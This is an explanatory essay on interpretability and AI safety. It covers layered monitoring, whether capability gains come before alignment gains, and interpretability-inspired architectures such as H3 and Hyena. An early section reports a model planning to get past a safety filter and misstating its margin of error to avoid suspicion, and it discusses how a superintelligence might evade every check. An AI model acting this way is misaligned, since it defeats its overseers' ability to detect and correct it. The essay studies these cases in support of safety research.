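In May 2025 Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that interpretability would not make superintelligence reliably safe. He was replying to the argument, which he had once believed, that people should rely on interpretability to find out whether an AI is aligned. The reasoning was that a deceptive AI can write whatever its developers hope to read but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Amodei, whose essay prompted the reply, had expressed a related hope, that better interpretability would let developers set limits on a model's possible errors.

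Nanda thought this argument applied a much stricter standard to an AI's words than to the tools for reading its thoughts. Sparse autoencoders miss part of what a network does, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. A network also seems to have a long tail of odd rules and half-learned special cases alongside its clean structure. He guessed that deception would belong to the clean part, but he could not be sure. Above all, a researcher may find a circuit for deception, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. Nanda asked whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

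He therefore wanted developers to combine several imperfect checks. Suppose that each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, three checks together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand, which is about the level Nanda tentatively suggested as "high reliability". But if the same actions get past all three, the extra checks add nothing. Interpretability is valuable in this scheme because it tends to fail in different cases from methods that look only at what a model writes, so it can help even when it is no more accurate than they are.

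Probes could be the outermost layer. They take so little compute that a company can run them all the time and follow up with a slower check, such as having another AI read the model's reasoning, when a probe flags something. The summary of Nanda's 2025 interview with Wiblin lists as key findings that probes outperformed more complex techniques and that sparse autoencoders fell short of early expectations. Nanda also thought interpretability could make other tests harder to fool, for instance by making a model treat a test as real. Anthropic's experiment with test awareness took this approach.

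Results from 2026 partly support him. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a program, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the text contained nothing about concealment. The tool that describes activations in English instead suggested that the model saw its plan as legitimate. The ordinary filter caught the second attempt as well. Each check contributed something, but none would have been safe to rely on alone.

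In another case, the model came across the answer to a task by accident, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the reasoning could have caught the deception. The features also showed that the search that exposed the answer was probably an honest mistake, because no suspicious features were active until the answer appeared.

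Layers might still fail to contain a superintelligence. A system that knew about all the checks could look for actions that got past all of them, and the multiplication above would no longer apply. Nanda finds it exceptionally hard to reason about how a much smarter system might evade his plans. His case rests more on the period before that, when AI may be dangerous but is still far easier to control. He also made an exception for what large numbers of AIs working on interpretability might discover, because he did not feel able to predict it. MIRI's writers care most about the later stage, so they can agree with much of his argument and still be far more pessimistic.

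### Would gradual progress leave time to correct mistakes?

The first-attempt argument is somewhat weaker if AI improves in small steps, because developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe and fix problems while they still can. Kraus thinks this could work, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and the first ones strong enough to take over. Olah's case for auditing, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, also relies on the hope of a second try, which developers get only if the audit finds the fault.

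In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they say their argument does not require them. They argue that however small the steps, there has to be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and it will differ from all the earlier ones in ways that matter. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* made the same point, saying that even if the transition is continuous, methods developed before it still need to work afterward.

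Another participant in that discussion accepted that the two situations differ but thought they might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Soares's examples show that a theory can fail when conditions change, but not how often this happens. That depends on which conditions change and what the theory leaves out, and nobody yet understands AI well enough to determine either. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the first-attempt argument, although even a moderate chance of failure would be alarming if people could not try again.

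Extra time would probably help in either case. In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one writer thought slow progress would give safety measures a better chance, but doubted that researchers would use the time to make the necessary discoveries. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) surveys the four years of progress since *AGI Ruin* and concludes that the work will very likely not be finished in time.

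Experiments in 2026 have shown that some safety methods carry over to new conditions and others do not. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce deception in a small model, and the best method they found still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models given extra training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The training affected behaviour in situations close to the documents, but when the models worked as agents, OpenAI could not tell them apart from models without it.

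Interpretability tools have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that the effect of a single feature on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed in the later stages of training, so a test on one version could mislead researchers about the next. If progress is gradual, they can repeat the test on every version, as long as each is still safe to study.

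## Why would understanding an AI help people make it more capable?

Soares thinks that anyone who learns enough about an AI to point it at a chosen goal will also learn how to make it more powerful, and that the extra power will probably come first. He argued for this ordering claim most fully in October 2023, as the first obstacle in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. What he describes could easily happen, but his argument does not show that it must. One of his own beliefs about AI progress also makes the danger look smaller than he suggests.

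### The argument step by step

Soares did not number his steps, but they are roughly these:

1. A trained network is a tangle of accidents and shortcuts that happen to work.
2. Nobody can reliably aim such a network at a goal without first untangling it.
3. Untangling a network also removes waste and errors, which makes it more capable.
4. The waste is easier to see than the misdirection.
5. So the first big capability gains will come before the first big alignment gains, and alignment will stay behind.

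Soares argued that complicated systems often look tidier from the outside than they are. A program can seem to run smoothly until someone reads the code and finds decades of old hacks, and a bureaucracy can seem competent until someone learns about the feuds between its vice-presidents. He expects the inside of a language model to be similarly messy, though he allowed a small chance that it will turn out to be simple and elegant. He also expects that people who could see how the model calculates its answers would see that it does not care about the tasks they give it, at least not in a way that would work out well if it became far more powerful.

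A tangled system is inefficient and often wrong, and one part sometimes undermines another. Soares expects an untangled one to reach accurate conclusions and notice opportunities faster. He also guesses that people will find it easier to spot the stupid things an AI is doing than to work out its aims. He applies the same reasoning to most potentially useful alignment research and to the hope that AI will do that research, since he expects AI to help with capabilities long before it can help with alignment.

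The conclusion also depends on what other people do. Soares imagines "someone nearby" taking a few capability insights each time alignment researchers learn something, until an AI becomes dangerously capable. If the researchers could keep their findings private, the order of their discoveries would matter much less.

In a footnote, Soares makes an exception for an AI that is already correcting its own flaws and improving its own architecture. Someone who understood a snapshot of such a system might find little left to improve, but still see that its goals were wrong. This doesn't reassure Soares, because he predicts that people in that position are about to die. But the exception shows that the order depends partly on how much waste is left to find. If engineers have already removed most of it by trial and error, an interpretability researcher has fewer easy improvements to stumble on.

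### Where the idea came from

MIRI was already asking in 2018 whether its own theoretical work might speed up AI. In its research update that year, it used two analogies from mathematics.

One was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. An ordinary program stores a single number, while interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound and calculates with both:

√[3.9, 4.1] ≈ [1.97, 2.03]

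A user who knows that the input lies between 3.9 and 4.1 can be sure that its square root lies between the results for those two numbers. The method took careful thought to develop, but it is no use to someone who only wants faster calculations. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out like this, MIRI should share it as widely as possible.

The other analogy was probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. This is true even though it cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. MIRI found it plausible that a successful theory of alignable AI would likewise lead to new capabilities research. In that case, it was much less clear that publishing would do more good than harm.

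MIRI did not say which outcome it expected, and thought it very hard to predict what other ideas an insight might lead to. It worried less about the second outcome if AGI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research. That reassurance applies less to interpretability, because its findings are about the kind of network companies already train. Companies could use a finding without waiting for someone to turn a theory into a working method.

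Soares later became willing to guess whether capabilities or alignment would benefit first. In his July 2022 survey of alignment plans, he wrote in brackets that "some grim part of me" expected capabilities to benefit first, but he gave no argument for it. In April 2023, posting as So8res, he wrote that there was a tradeoff, and that the field might come across serious capability improvements before it saved anyone. The October post gave the reasoning but no measurements to support it.

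### An invented example

Suppose a language model reads a 200-page contract and answers questions, but often misses terms from the early pages. A researcher traces the fault to a circuit in the middle of the network. After any sentence that looks like a summary, the circuit marks the earlier pages as finished, and later layers take less information from them. In the training data, writers usually repeated anything important after a summary, so the shortcut rarely caused a mistake. The researcher weakens the circuit, and the model now answers 840 of a thousand questions about long documents correctly, up from 610.

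Her company can use the fix that afternoon. If she publishes it, other companies can look for a similar circuit in their own models, and anyone designing a new architecture can try to avoid the fault. None of them needs a theory of the model's goals, because they can see from the test score that the change worked. The fix may also help an AI agent follow a long plan, whatever the plan is for.

An alignment researcher also benefits, because when the model leaves a fact out of a report, he can now check whether it lost the fact or still had it. But he doesn't know why a model would leave out a fact it had, whether the model has any lasting goal, where in the network to look for one, or whether more training would change it. He also has no list of a thousand questions to check his answers against.

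Soares expects this pattern, but we could just as easily imagine a researcher who looks for circuits that hide mistakes and finds one of those first. The example shows how the ordering claim could come true, but each of its steps needs separate evidence.

### Does anyone need to untangle a network to aim it?

There is good evidence that networks are messy. InceptionV1, for example, spreads a car feature over its dog neurons. But a messy system can still be robust. One commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* pointed out that when researchers remove parts of a network, later parts often correct the resulting errors without retraining. Experienced machine learning researchers have also written bugs that partly cancelled each other out, without noticing until later. If trained networks contain accidents that compensate for one another, removing one of them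 could make the network worse.

The step from messiness to aiming is more doubtful. Another commenter objected that Soares was conflating two kinds of understanding. To make a network behave well in new situations, developers need an architecture and a training plan that reliably produce certain large-scale properties. To rewrite it as what the commenter called a "gleaming wasteless machine", they would need to understand its algorithms in fine detail, know what problems it will face, and be able to search for better solutions. The commenter thought it far too hasty to assume that developers must understand the algorithms in that much detail to get the large-scale properties.

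In the same discussion of *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a commenter who agreed with most of the post suggested a possible way around the obstacle. Researchers might learn to recognise a few properties that matter for safety, such as whether a system is reporting what it believes, across a large class of AI systems. They could do this without explaining most of each network or removing most of its waste. The commenter did not think success was likely, but placed much of their hope for a good outcome in this approach. If it worked, researchers could align AI before learning enough about how it works to make it more capable.

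In 2025, Anthropic proposed a less ambitious approach for AI at about the level of a human expert. It would rely on many separate checks, including interpretability audits, which Anthropic compares to bumpers that let a badly aimed ball reach its target. Anthropic argues that, even without further breakthroughs, such checks could remove almost all the risk of unknowingly giving a misaligned system of this kind the chance to do severe harm. Soares is mainly concerned with more powerful systems, so both positions can be right. The need to untangle a network may grow with its power, and developers might get a good deal of safety from partial understanding before that need becomes pressing.

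### Would an untangled network be more capable?

A small network that Nanda studied is a useful test of the idea that understanding exposes waste. The network does modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda found that it turns the numbers into angles and combines them with identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

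According to a colleague's paraphrase of his reply under the October post, Soares said that if nobody had thought of this algorithm before, people would have learned a new way to build an adder. But a programmer can already do the same sum in one short line of code. Nanda's explanation showed that the network's method was very wasteful, and it didn't make anyone better at addition. Understanding a network would add to capabilities only where the network can do something that people don't already know how to do better.

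Large models can do many such things, so this limit may not matter for long. Yet in the same reply Soares said that nobody had yet understood how an AI does something people can't program and then built a better algorithm by hand. He meant this as evidence of how little people understand, but it also means that, by his own account in 2023, the clearest kind of example for this step did not exist.

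Olah had considered the question in 2019, in the discussion of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. One participant argued that understanding what a particular network has learned would be great for safety, while understanding why an architecture or training method works well would mostly help capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. Researchers learn little more from a typical experiment than whether the error went up or down, and they could learn far more from an explanation of the network. In InceptionV1, for instance, a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature forms in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there would help the network recognise shapes.

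His team spent some time reaching this tentative conclusion. Meanwhile, someone else had added a lot of new layers, tried a dozen other changes, and produced a much better network. An explanation that reveals waste therefore speeds up capabilities only if it leads researchers to an improvement with less effort than trying things at random. That was hard to do in 2019 because trying things at random worked so well. Olah also asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He expected the field to grow much faster once it could do that, and saw that it would then also be helping capabilities.

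Some sceptics believe that a model's quality inherently conflicts with how well people can interpret it, so the best models will always be opaque. Christopher Potts of Stanford University describes and responds to this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. If the sceptics were right, interpretability would be rather like interval arithmetic, and a network that people could understand would not outperform one they couldn't. But companies would then have little reason to use the network people could understand, so much of the hope for alignment would disappear along with the danger Soares describes.

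### Do the capability gains have to come first?

Soares calls the order his guess. The best support for it may be his second obstacle, that people find it hard to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. He imagines one team telling a regulator that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI failed a test of whether it could deceive people, and a third that its AI seems submissive. A regulator who does not know what is missing can't easily choose between them. Capability gains are much easier to recognise because developers can usually measure them. An alignment gain might therefore have little effect for years because nobody could show that it was real.

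A commenter on the October post described an obvious case of misdirection. They had trained a language model to write text that scored well with a second model, which answered yes or no to questions about each text. The second model was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The first model became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else. Developers usually guard against this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty failed because even the original model is likely to write another "yes" after several in a row.

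People noticed this fault without interpretability, so misdirection is not always harder to see than waste. The remedies support Soares more. The usual one is to stop training before the model collapses. The commenter ranked it last of four because the training done before that point has already pushed the model some way towards the fault. A developer who stops early gets a usable product that still has part of the misdirection.

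What researchers find first also depends on what they look for. When Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Mythos Preview, they searched for and found features related to deception and unsafe behaviour. Researchers looking for wasted computation would have found different things. Safety-minded researchers therefore have some control over what is found first, at least while they do most of the searching. They would probably lose that control if the much larger number of people working on capabilities took up the same tools.

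The same research gave the Wright brothers better performance and better control, before they had an engine. A commenter on the October post had heard people praise the brothers for solving steering before they made aircraft more capable, and thought this account was wrong. The brothers found that the published data on wings was unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their 1902 glider, which still had no engine, flew much better than their earlier ones and was the first aircraft with active control over roll, pitch and yaw.

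Other participants answered that AI developers can get much further without understanding than the Wrights could. That is a fair objection to using the brothers as a guide to AI, but they remain a counterexample to any general rule that capability gains come first. A comment by AI researcher Richard Ngo on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) makes a firm order even harder to defend. Ngo argues that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He was objecting to pessimism about interpretability's benefits, but his point applies equally to forecasts of its harms, and it is close to what MIRI said in 2018.

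Soares has another argument that works even if the order is uncertain. In *A note about differential technological development*, he rejects the common defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. A finding that saves 50 researcher-years of the shared work and brings AGI forward by two years reduces the total work alignment needs, but it also leaves two fewer years to finish the four long projects.

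These numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on whether alignment includes projects like that. The author of one reply questioned whether the arrival date was the right thing to worry about, and cared more about the time people would have between understanding the basic shape of AGI and facing strong superintelligence. He or she guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. Keeping the systems people build close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it. On that view, some early capability gains would be useful because they would leave less room for a sudden jump later.

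### Is interpretability dangerous if companies don't need it?

In the October post, Soares also says that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to be one that reveals little about how AI works. He draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. This is in tension with the ordering claim, because if companies make most of their progress without understanding their models, an explanation of those models may not help them much.

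The two beliefs are compatible, because a company can enlarge its models and use interpretability findings as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company quadruples its effective computing power every year, and that one finding makes its training 25% more efficient. The finding brings every later model forward by

log 1.25 / log 4 ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months. Ten independent findings of this size would save about nineteen months. A single insight is therefore not very dangerous when progress is this fast, but a long series of them could be.

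The bitter lesson thus makes interpretability both less necessary for capabilities and less dangerous, though not harmless. It doesn't reduce the need for interpretability in alignment, since Soares believes that people can't align a superintelligence without understanding it. If capabilities researchers can manage without interpretability and alignment researchers can't, that is a reason to do more of it. Soares's premises support this conclusion at least as well as they support his warning.

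Olah drew roughly this conclusion in 2019. He thought existing methods were so far from principled model design that he expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it accelerated capabilities. This reverses the ordering claim. He added that he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

One participant in the 2019 discussion worried that opaque methods might never reach general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs might get there without being reliable enough to align. In that case, partial understanding would be what made AI dangerous. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque AI was already quite powerful. But he accepted that AGI might still be much harder to reach without understanding how the systems work.

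### Olah's case for routes that are easier to align

Hubinger reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah thought the main question about speeding up capabilities was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the best. If it can, interpretability will speed up capabilities but also move the field towards building systems that people understand. If it can't, interpretability will do neither, but auditing is useful in both cases.

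Hubinger developed this into a more general argument in the discussion. There are many possible routes to AGI, some shorter than others and some easier to align. Interpretability opens up new routes that are easier to align. Even if one of these is also the shortest, and companies take it without considering safety, they will still be on a safer route than before. This is a good answer to the view that faster progress is purely a loss.

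The argument is weaker if companies can use interpretability to make faster progress without understanding the models they build. A participant imagined the field as a mixture of theorists, who try to explain AI, and experimenters, who put systems together by trial and error. The theorists explain the best current models, and the experimenters use those explanations to narrow their search before going back to trial and error. They soon have better models that nobody understands, so the theorists have to start again. This is very close to Soares's picture of alignment always trying to catch up, and it does not require the experimenters to adopt deliberate design.

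Soares responded to a related plan in July 2022, in an imaginary conversation with Hubinger. The imagined Hubinger wants to find a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, and then publish it, since nobody would go to the trouble of making their AI misaligned. Soares replied that this makes the original problem harder, because someone would have to find a method that always keeps an AI aligned through the sharp left turn, rather than one that merely can, and then persuade everyone to use it. He also doubted that alignment and capabilities would stay as closely linked after the turn as they are in current systems.

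This does not contradict his later claim that alignment and capabilities are intertwined. He thinks that researchers will learn about the two together, but that an AI can become more capable without becoming better aligned. Humans get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and he expects AI to make similar gains outside its original training. His reply explains why an easier route today might not stay easier, but it does not settle whether interpretability could open such a route.

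*On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a recent version of Olah's hope. It expresses confidence that people can move from "powerful-but-unreliable AI to intentionally designed systems". Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true. Even so, the essay says the question is whether it can happen before superintelligent models are in wide use. An optimist can therefore agree with Soares that timing is what matters but disagree about how it will work out.

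### Will companies adopt safety work that pays?

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post from February 2024, treats the overlap between safety and capabilities as an opportunity. People in the field often speak of an "alignment tax", meaning what a company loses by making its AI safer. The post defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. Companies under competitive pressure will try to avoid the taxes but will take the windfalls without being persuaded.

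Interpretability tools are one of the post's examples, since a company that sells them has a reason to make their output truthful and useful. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. An outside tester found an early version of GPT-4 "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI used RLHF to produce a version that was both safer and easier to sell.

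*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* makes the same case by comparing alignment to solar and wind power, which people used to dismiss as expensive luxuries but which are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. RLHF has spread in a similar way. Nearly all the major AI companies use it because it is useful, not necessarily because they care about alignment. This is good evidence that companies adopt safety techniques they find useful.

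It is weaker evidence that those techniques will align a superintelligence, and Soares would dispute that part of the definition. In October 2023 he complained that AI companies were using the word "alignment" for superficial results, such as an AI that doesn't say bad words. If RLHF mainly produces results of that kind, it is a commercial success but only a small step towards what he means by alignment. The energy analogy also overlooks that a safer training method does not replace a capability gain the way a solar farm can replace a coal plant. A company can profit from both, and the windfalls argument gives it no reason to wait for the safety work before using the rest.

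MIRI's researchers answered an earlier version of this idea, Armstrong's plan to start with present-day systems and sell alignment as a service. He expected demand because companies value programs that don't misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Bensinger objected that this would take resources away from the AGI problem. He feared people would think they were "knocking that problem out of the park" because their image classifiers behaved well. His objection applies to windfalls in general, but it is less persuasive against interpretability, which he considered the real bottleneck.

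Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, also treat alignment as both a commercial and a safety matter. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. This fits the windfalls argument, because if companies will pay for the profitable work themselves, public money does more good elsewhere. Some of the work Soares cares about most may never be profitable within a year, so windfalls would do little for it.

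The windfalls post presents Elicit, an AI research assistant which its author works on, as the best existing example of a windfall. But the post acknowledges that markets have limits, because start-ups rarely look more than a month or two ahead and a company that finds a windfall will want to keep it secret. It therefore also recommends regulation and many independent layers of defence.

The safest windfalls would be those that resemble interval arithmetic. In Amodei's example, the law requires explanations for loan decisions, so a lender might pay for a tool that provides them even if the model became no better at predicting who will repay. Money from such customers could support interpretability research without making AI more capable. But the same tool might also help someone find the circuit that makes a model lose track of the early pages of a contract, and the company that built it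 would have good reason to sell it for both purposes.

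## Has interpretability research made AI more capable so far?

Interpretability research has made some AI models more capable, but most of the measured gains are small and come from models far smaller than the best current ones. The first gains came years before interpretability was much use for safety, and Soares had expected capability gains to come first. But he predicted large gains, and whether there has been one depends on how broadly one defines "interpretability".

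In 2023, people who thought interpretability research was already speeding up AI often pointed to H3 and Hyena, two designs for language models. Both were based partly on a discovery about how Transformers work internally.

### Induction heads

A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads copy information to each token from earlier ones. If a story mentions Captain Voss and "Captain" later appears again, a kind of attention head called an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to write "Voss". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, writes the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

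In a small two-layer model, this takes two heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how they work together. A head in the first layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so the position of "Voss" also records that "Captain" came just before. The induction head in the second layer looks for this information and so finds "Voss".

Disabling induction heads in such a model makes it worse at in-context learning, or picking up a pattern or task from the text in the prompt. The heads also form abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves. Larger models use more complicated versions of the mechanism, but the Anthropic paper set out to show that induction heads play a major role there too.

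### How H3 and Hyena used the discovery

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. If a text is twice as long, the comparisons take about four times as much computation. A state space model avoids this by passing a summary of fixed size from each token to the next:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the current token, written as numbers, x is the summary, and y is the output. The amount of computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. But in 2022, state space models were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting language.

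Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. The first came from research on induction heads. A model reads a string of 30 symbols containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, an older task called associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer 2. Existing state space models did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens that were far apart.

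They designed the H3 layer to do both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. SSM₁ stores the last few tokens. In the recall example, the first multiplication passes the 2 to SSM₂ because the token before it was "a". SSM₂ stores the 2, and the last multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again.

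The results below cover the artificial tasks and real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The hybrids use attention in only two layers.

| Layer | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity as a hybrid |
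|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

The models in the perplexity columns all had about 125 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text. H3's perplexity was nearly as low as the Transformer's, and the H3 hybrid's was lower. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and these also had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size.

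Two months later, an overlapping team introduced a more general design called Hyena (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023, *Hyena Hierarchy*). They again started from recall and induction tasks, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made them harder, for instance by adding more symbols. They used the tasks to identify three properties that seemed to make attention work so well: how it processes a text depends on the text, it needs no extra parameters for longer texts, and it can connect any two positions. Hyena has all three. It alternates multiplications like those in H3 with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all the earlier positions.

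With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast on texts of about 64,000. Poli and colleagues tested it on language only in models with fewer than a billion parameters. If the 20% saving had carried over to the largest models, it would have equalled about two months of progress at the growth rate assumed earlier.

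### How much credit does interpretability deserve?

Interpretability deserves little credit for the H3 hybrid's win over the Transformer. The H3 hybrid's perplexity was 1.0 better than the Transformer's, but adding two attention layers to an older model, Gated State Spaces, gave 0.8 of that improvement, with a perplexity of 19.8. Gated State Spaces had scored barely above chance on the induction task. The task also ranked the two older models in the wrong order, since S4D did much better on it than Gated State Spaces but slightly worse on real text.

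The case that interpretability has made AI more capable is stronger for models with no attention at all. H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But its designers borrowed only a test from interpretability, and H3 does not copy the pair of heads that researchers had found in Transformers. Someone could have invented the test without looking inside a model, though the research on induction heads gave a reason to believe that such a simple test mattered for real language.

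Part of H3's speed also came from ordinary engineering. Fu and colleagues wrote FlashConv, a program that doubled the speed of state space models on a standard set of long tasks by making better use of graphics chips. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of this line of research, calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of later programs of the same kind. It credits H3 as the first state space design to close most of the gap with attention. But neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the Transformer. H3 applied the same fixed rule to every token, and researchers moved on to models such as Mamba, which can treat tokens differently depending on what they are.

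*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts's 2025 essay, has a longer list of successes. It begins in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier to find a better classifier, which set a record on a standard test. It also includes Based, a later relative of H3, and "register tokens", which improved Transformers that process images. Potts also counts studies of what Transformers had learned about word order. Researchers found that the original method of tracking word order had limits, and replaced it with methods that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

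Handling long prompts is a major capability, and the best models have it. If the research behind it counts as interpretability, this is better evidence for Soares than H3 is. Potts admits that he is using "interpretability" broadly and that much of this analysis was informal. But the ordering claim is about understanding AI, whether or not the people who gained that understanding called themselves interpretability researchers. The broad reading is fair to Soares, but it makes his claim less useful as a warning about interpretability research, because engineers would study their models informally even if nobody worked on alignment.

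### Training a model to form induction heads

If induction heads are important, developers might save computation by getting models to form them earlier. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At the start of training, they inserted a short snippet before about half of the ordinary text examples, then gradually reduced this to none. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions used snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse, or a mixture of both kinds. The comparison models were trained only on natural text, with the same amount of computation.

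The repeated snippets strengthened the induction heads, but the models were hardly any better. At 1 billion parameters, the best of the three versions trained with the snippets averaged 24.3 on 14 standard tests, against 24.2 for the model trained on natural text. On a set of simpler tasks, such as picking the next item in a list, the natural-text model did best at that size. Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. Performance fell most in the models trained on natural text, so the extra heads in the others were probably largely redundant.

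*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a more promising result, though on even smaller models. Its researchers added artificial data while induction heads were forming during training, and the heads formed faster in all four models, which had between 14 and 160 million parameters. On the largest model, data chosen by studying the smallest worked better than data chosen by studying the largest itself. If that held more generally, companies could learn how to train a big model by examining a small one. But the comparison measured the strength of the heads, and Sabry and Belz's experiment is a good reason not to assume that stronger heads make a better model.

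Other ways of improving the training text have done much more. Sabry and Belz cite a 2024 method in which a language model rewrites messy web pages in a cleaner style. It made training on such pages about three times as fast and did not require knowing what happens inside the model.

### Cheaper adjustments to finished models

Some researchers use interpretability to decide which parts of a finished model to train further. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes several such methods. One, which identifies neurons that respond to particular languages, produced significant gains by updating less than 1% of the model. Another ranks attention heads by their effect on the output and changes only 0.01% of the parameters in the most influential layers. According to the survey, such methods often do as well as retraining the whole model, with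 far less computation and memory.

These savings are real, but they are measured against retraining the whole model, which is a weak baseline. Developers can already adapt a model with little compute by adding a small set of new parameters and training only those, without having to know what the old ones do. The savings also apply only to adapting an existing model, not to creating one, which takes much more compute.

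Interpretability could matter more for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers used attention patterns to decide which steps to reward or which attempts to sample. It describes the experiments as an initial success, but says the main challenge is still to turn such findings into better algorithms systematically.

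Interpretability has also helped people find particular faults. Transluce's correction of the 9.9 and 9.11 mistake is the clearest example. Charbel-Raphaël, in a later review of his 2023 critique of interpretability, mentions a customer whose prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens, a length at which even leading models ignored some of the instructions. According to its developers, a method based on sparse autoencoders controlled the model better than the alternatives and had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. Charbel-Raphaël found this interesting but thought it might still be a toy example.

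### Goodfire's plan to shape what a model learns

Goodfire wants interpretability to become a normal part of training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and at the same time announced a new research programme called intentional design.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its chief scientist Tom McGrath, illustrates the programme with training texts in which a pirate does arithmetic. A model trained on many of these texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. At present, developers must accept everything a text teaches or leave the text out. McGrath would use a sparse autoencoder to split each change to the model into labelled parts, then keep the arithmetic and remove the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate part does not work, because the model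 still learns the speech another way. McGrath says other algorithms do work, but so far only for fairly simple behaviour.

McGrath expects two main benefits. Models could learn from fewer examples, because developers could turn an expert's written comments into precise changes instead of reducing them to a single score, as ordinary training would. Developers could also see which unintended lessons a model was about to learn and prevent them. The same tools would provide both benefits, the first improving capabilities and the second alignment. He compares moving from ordinary training to intentional design with moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

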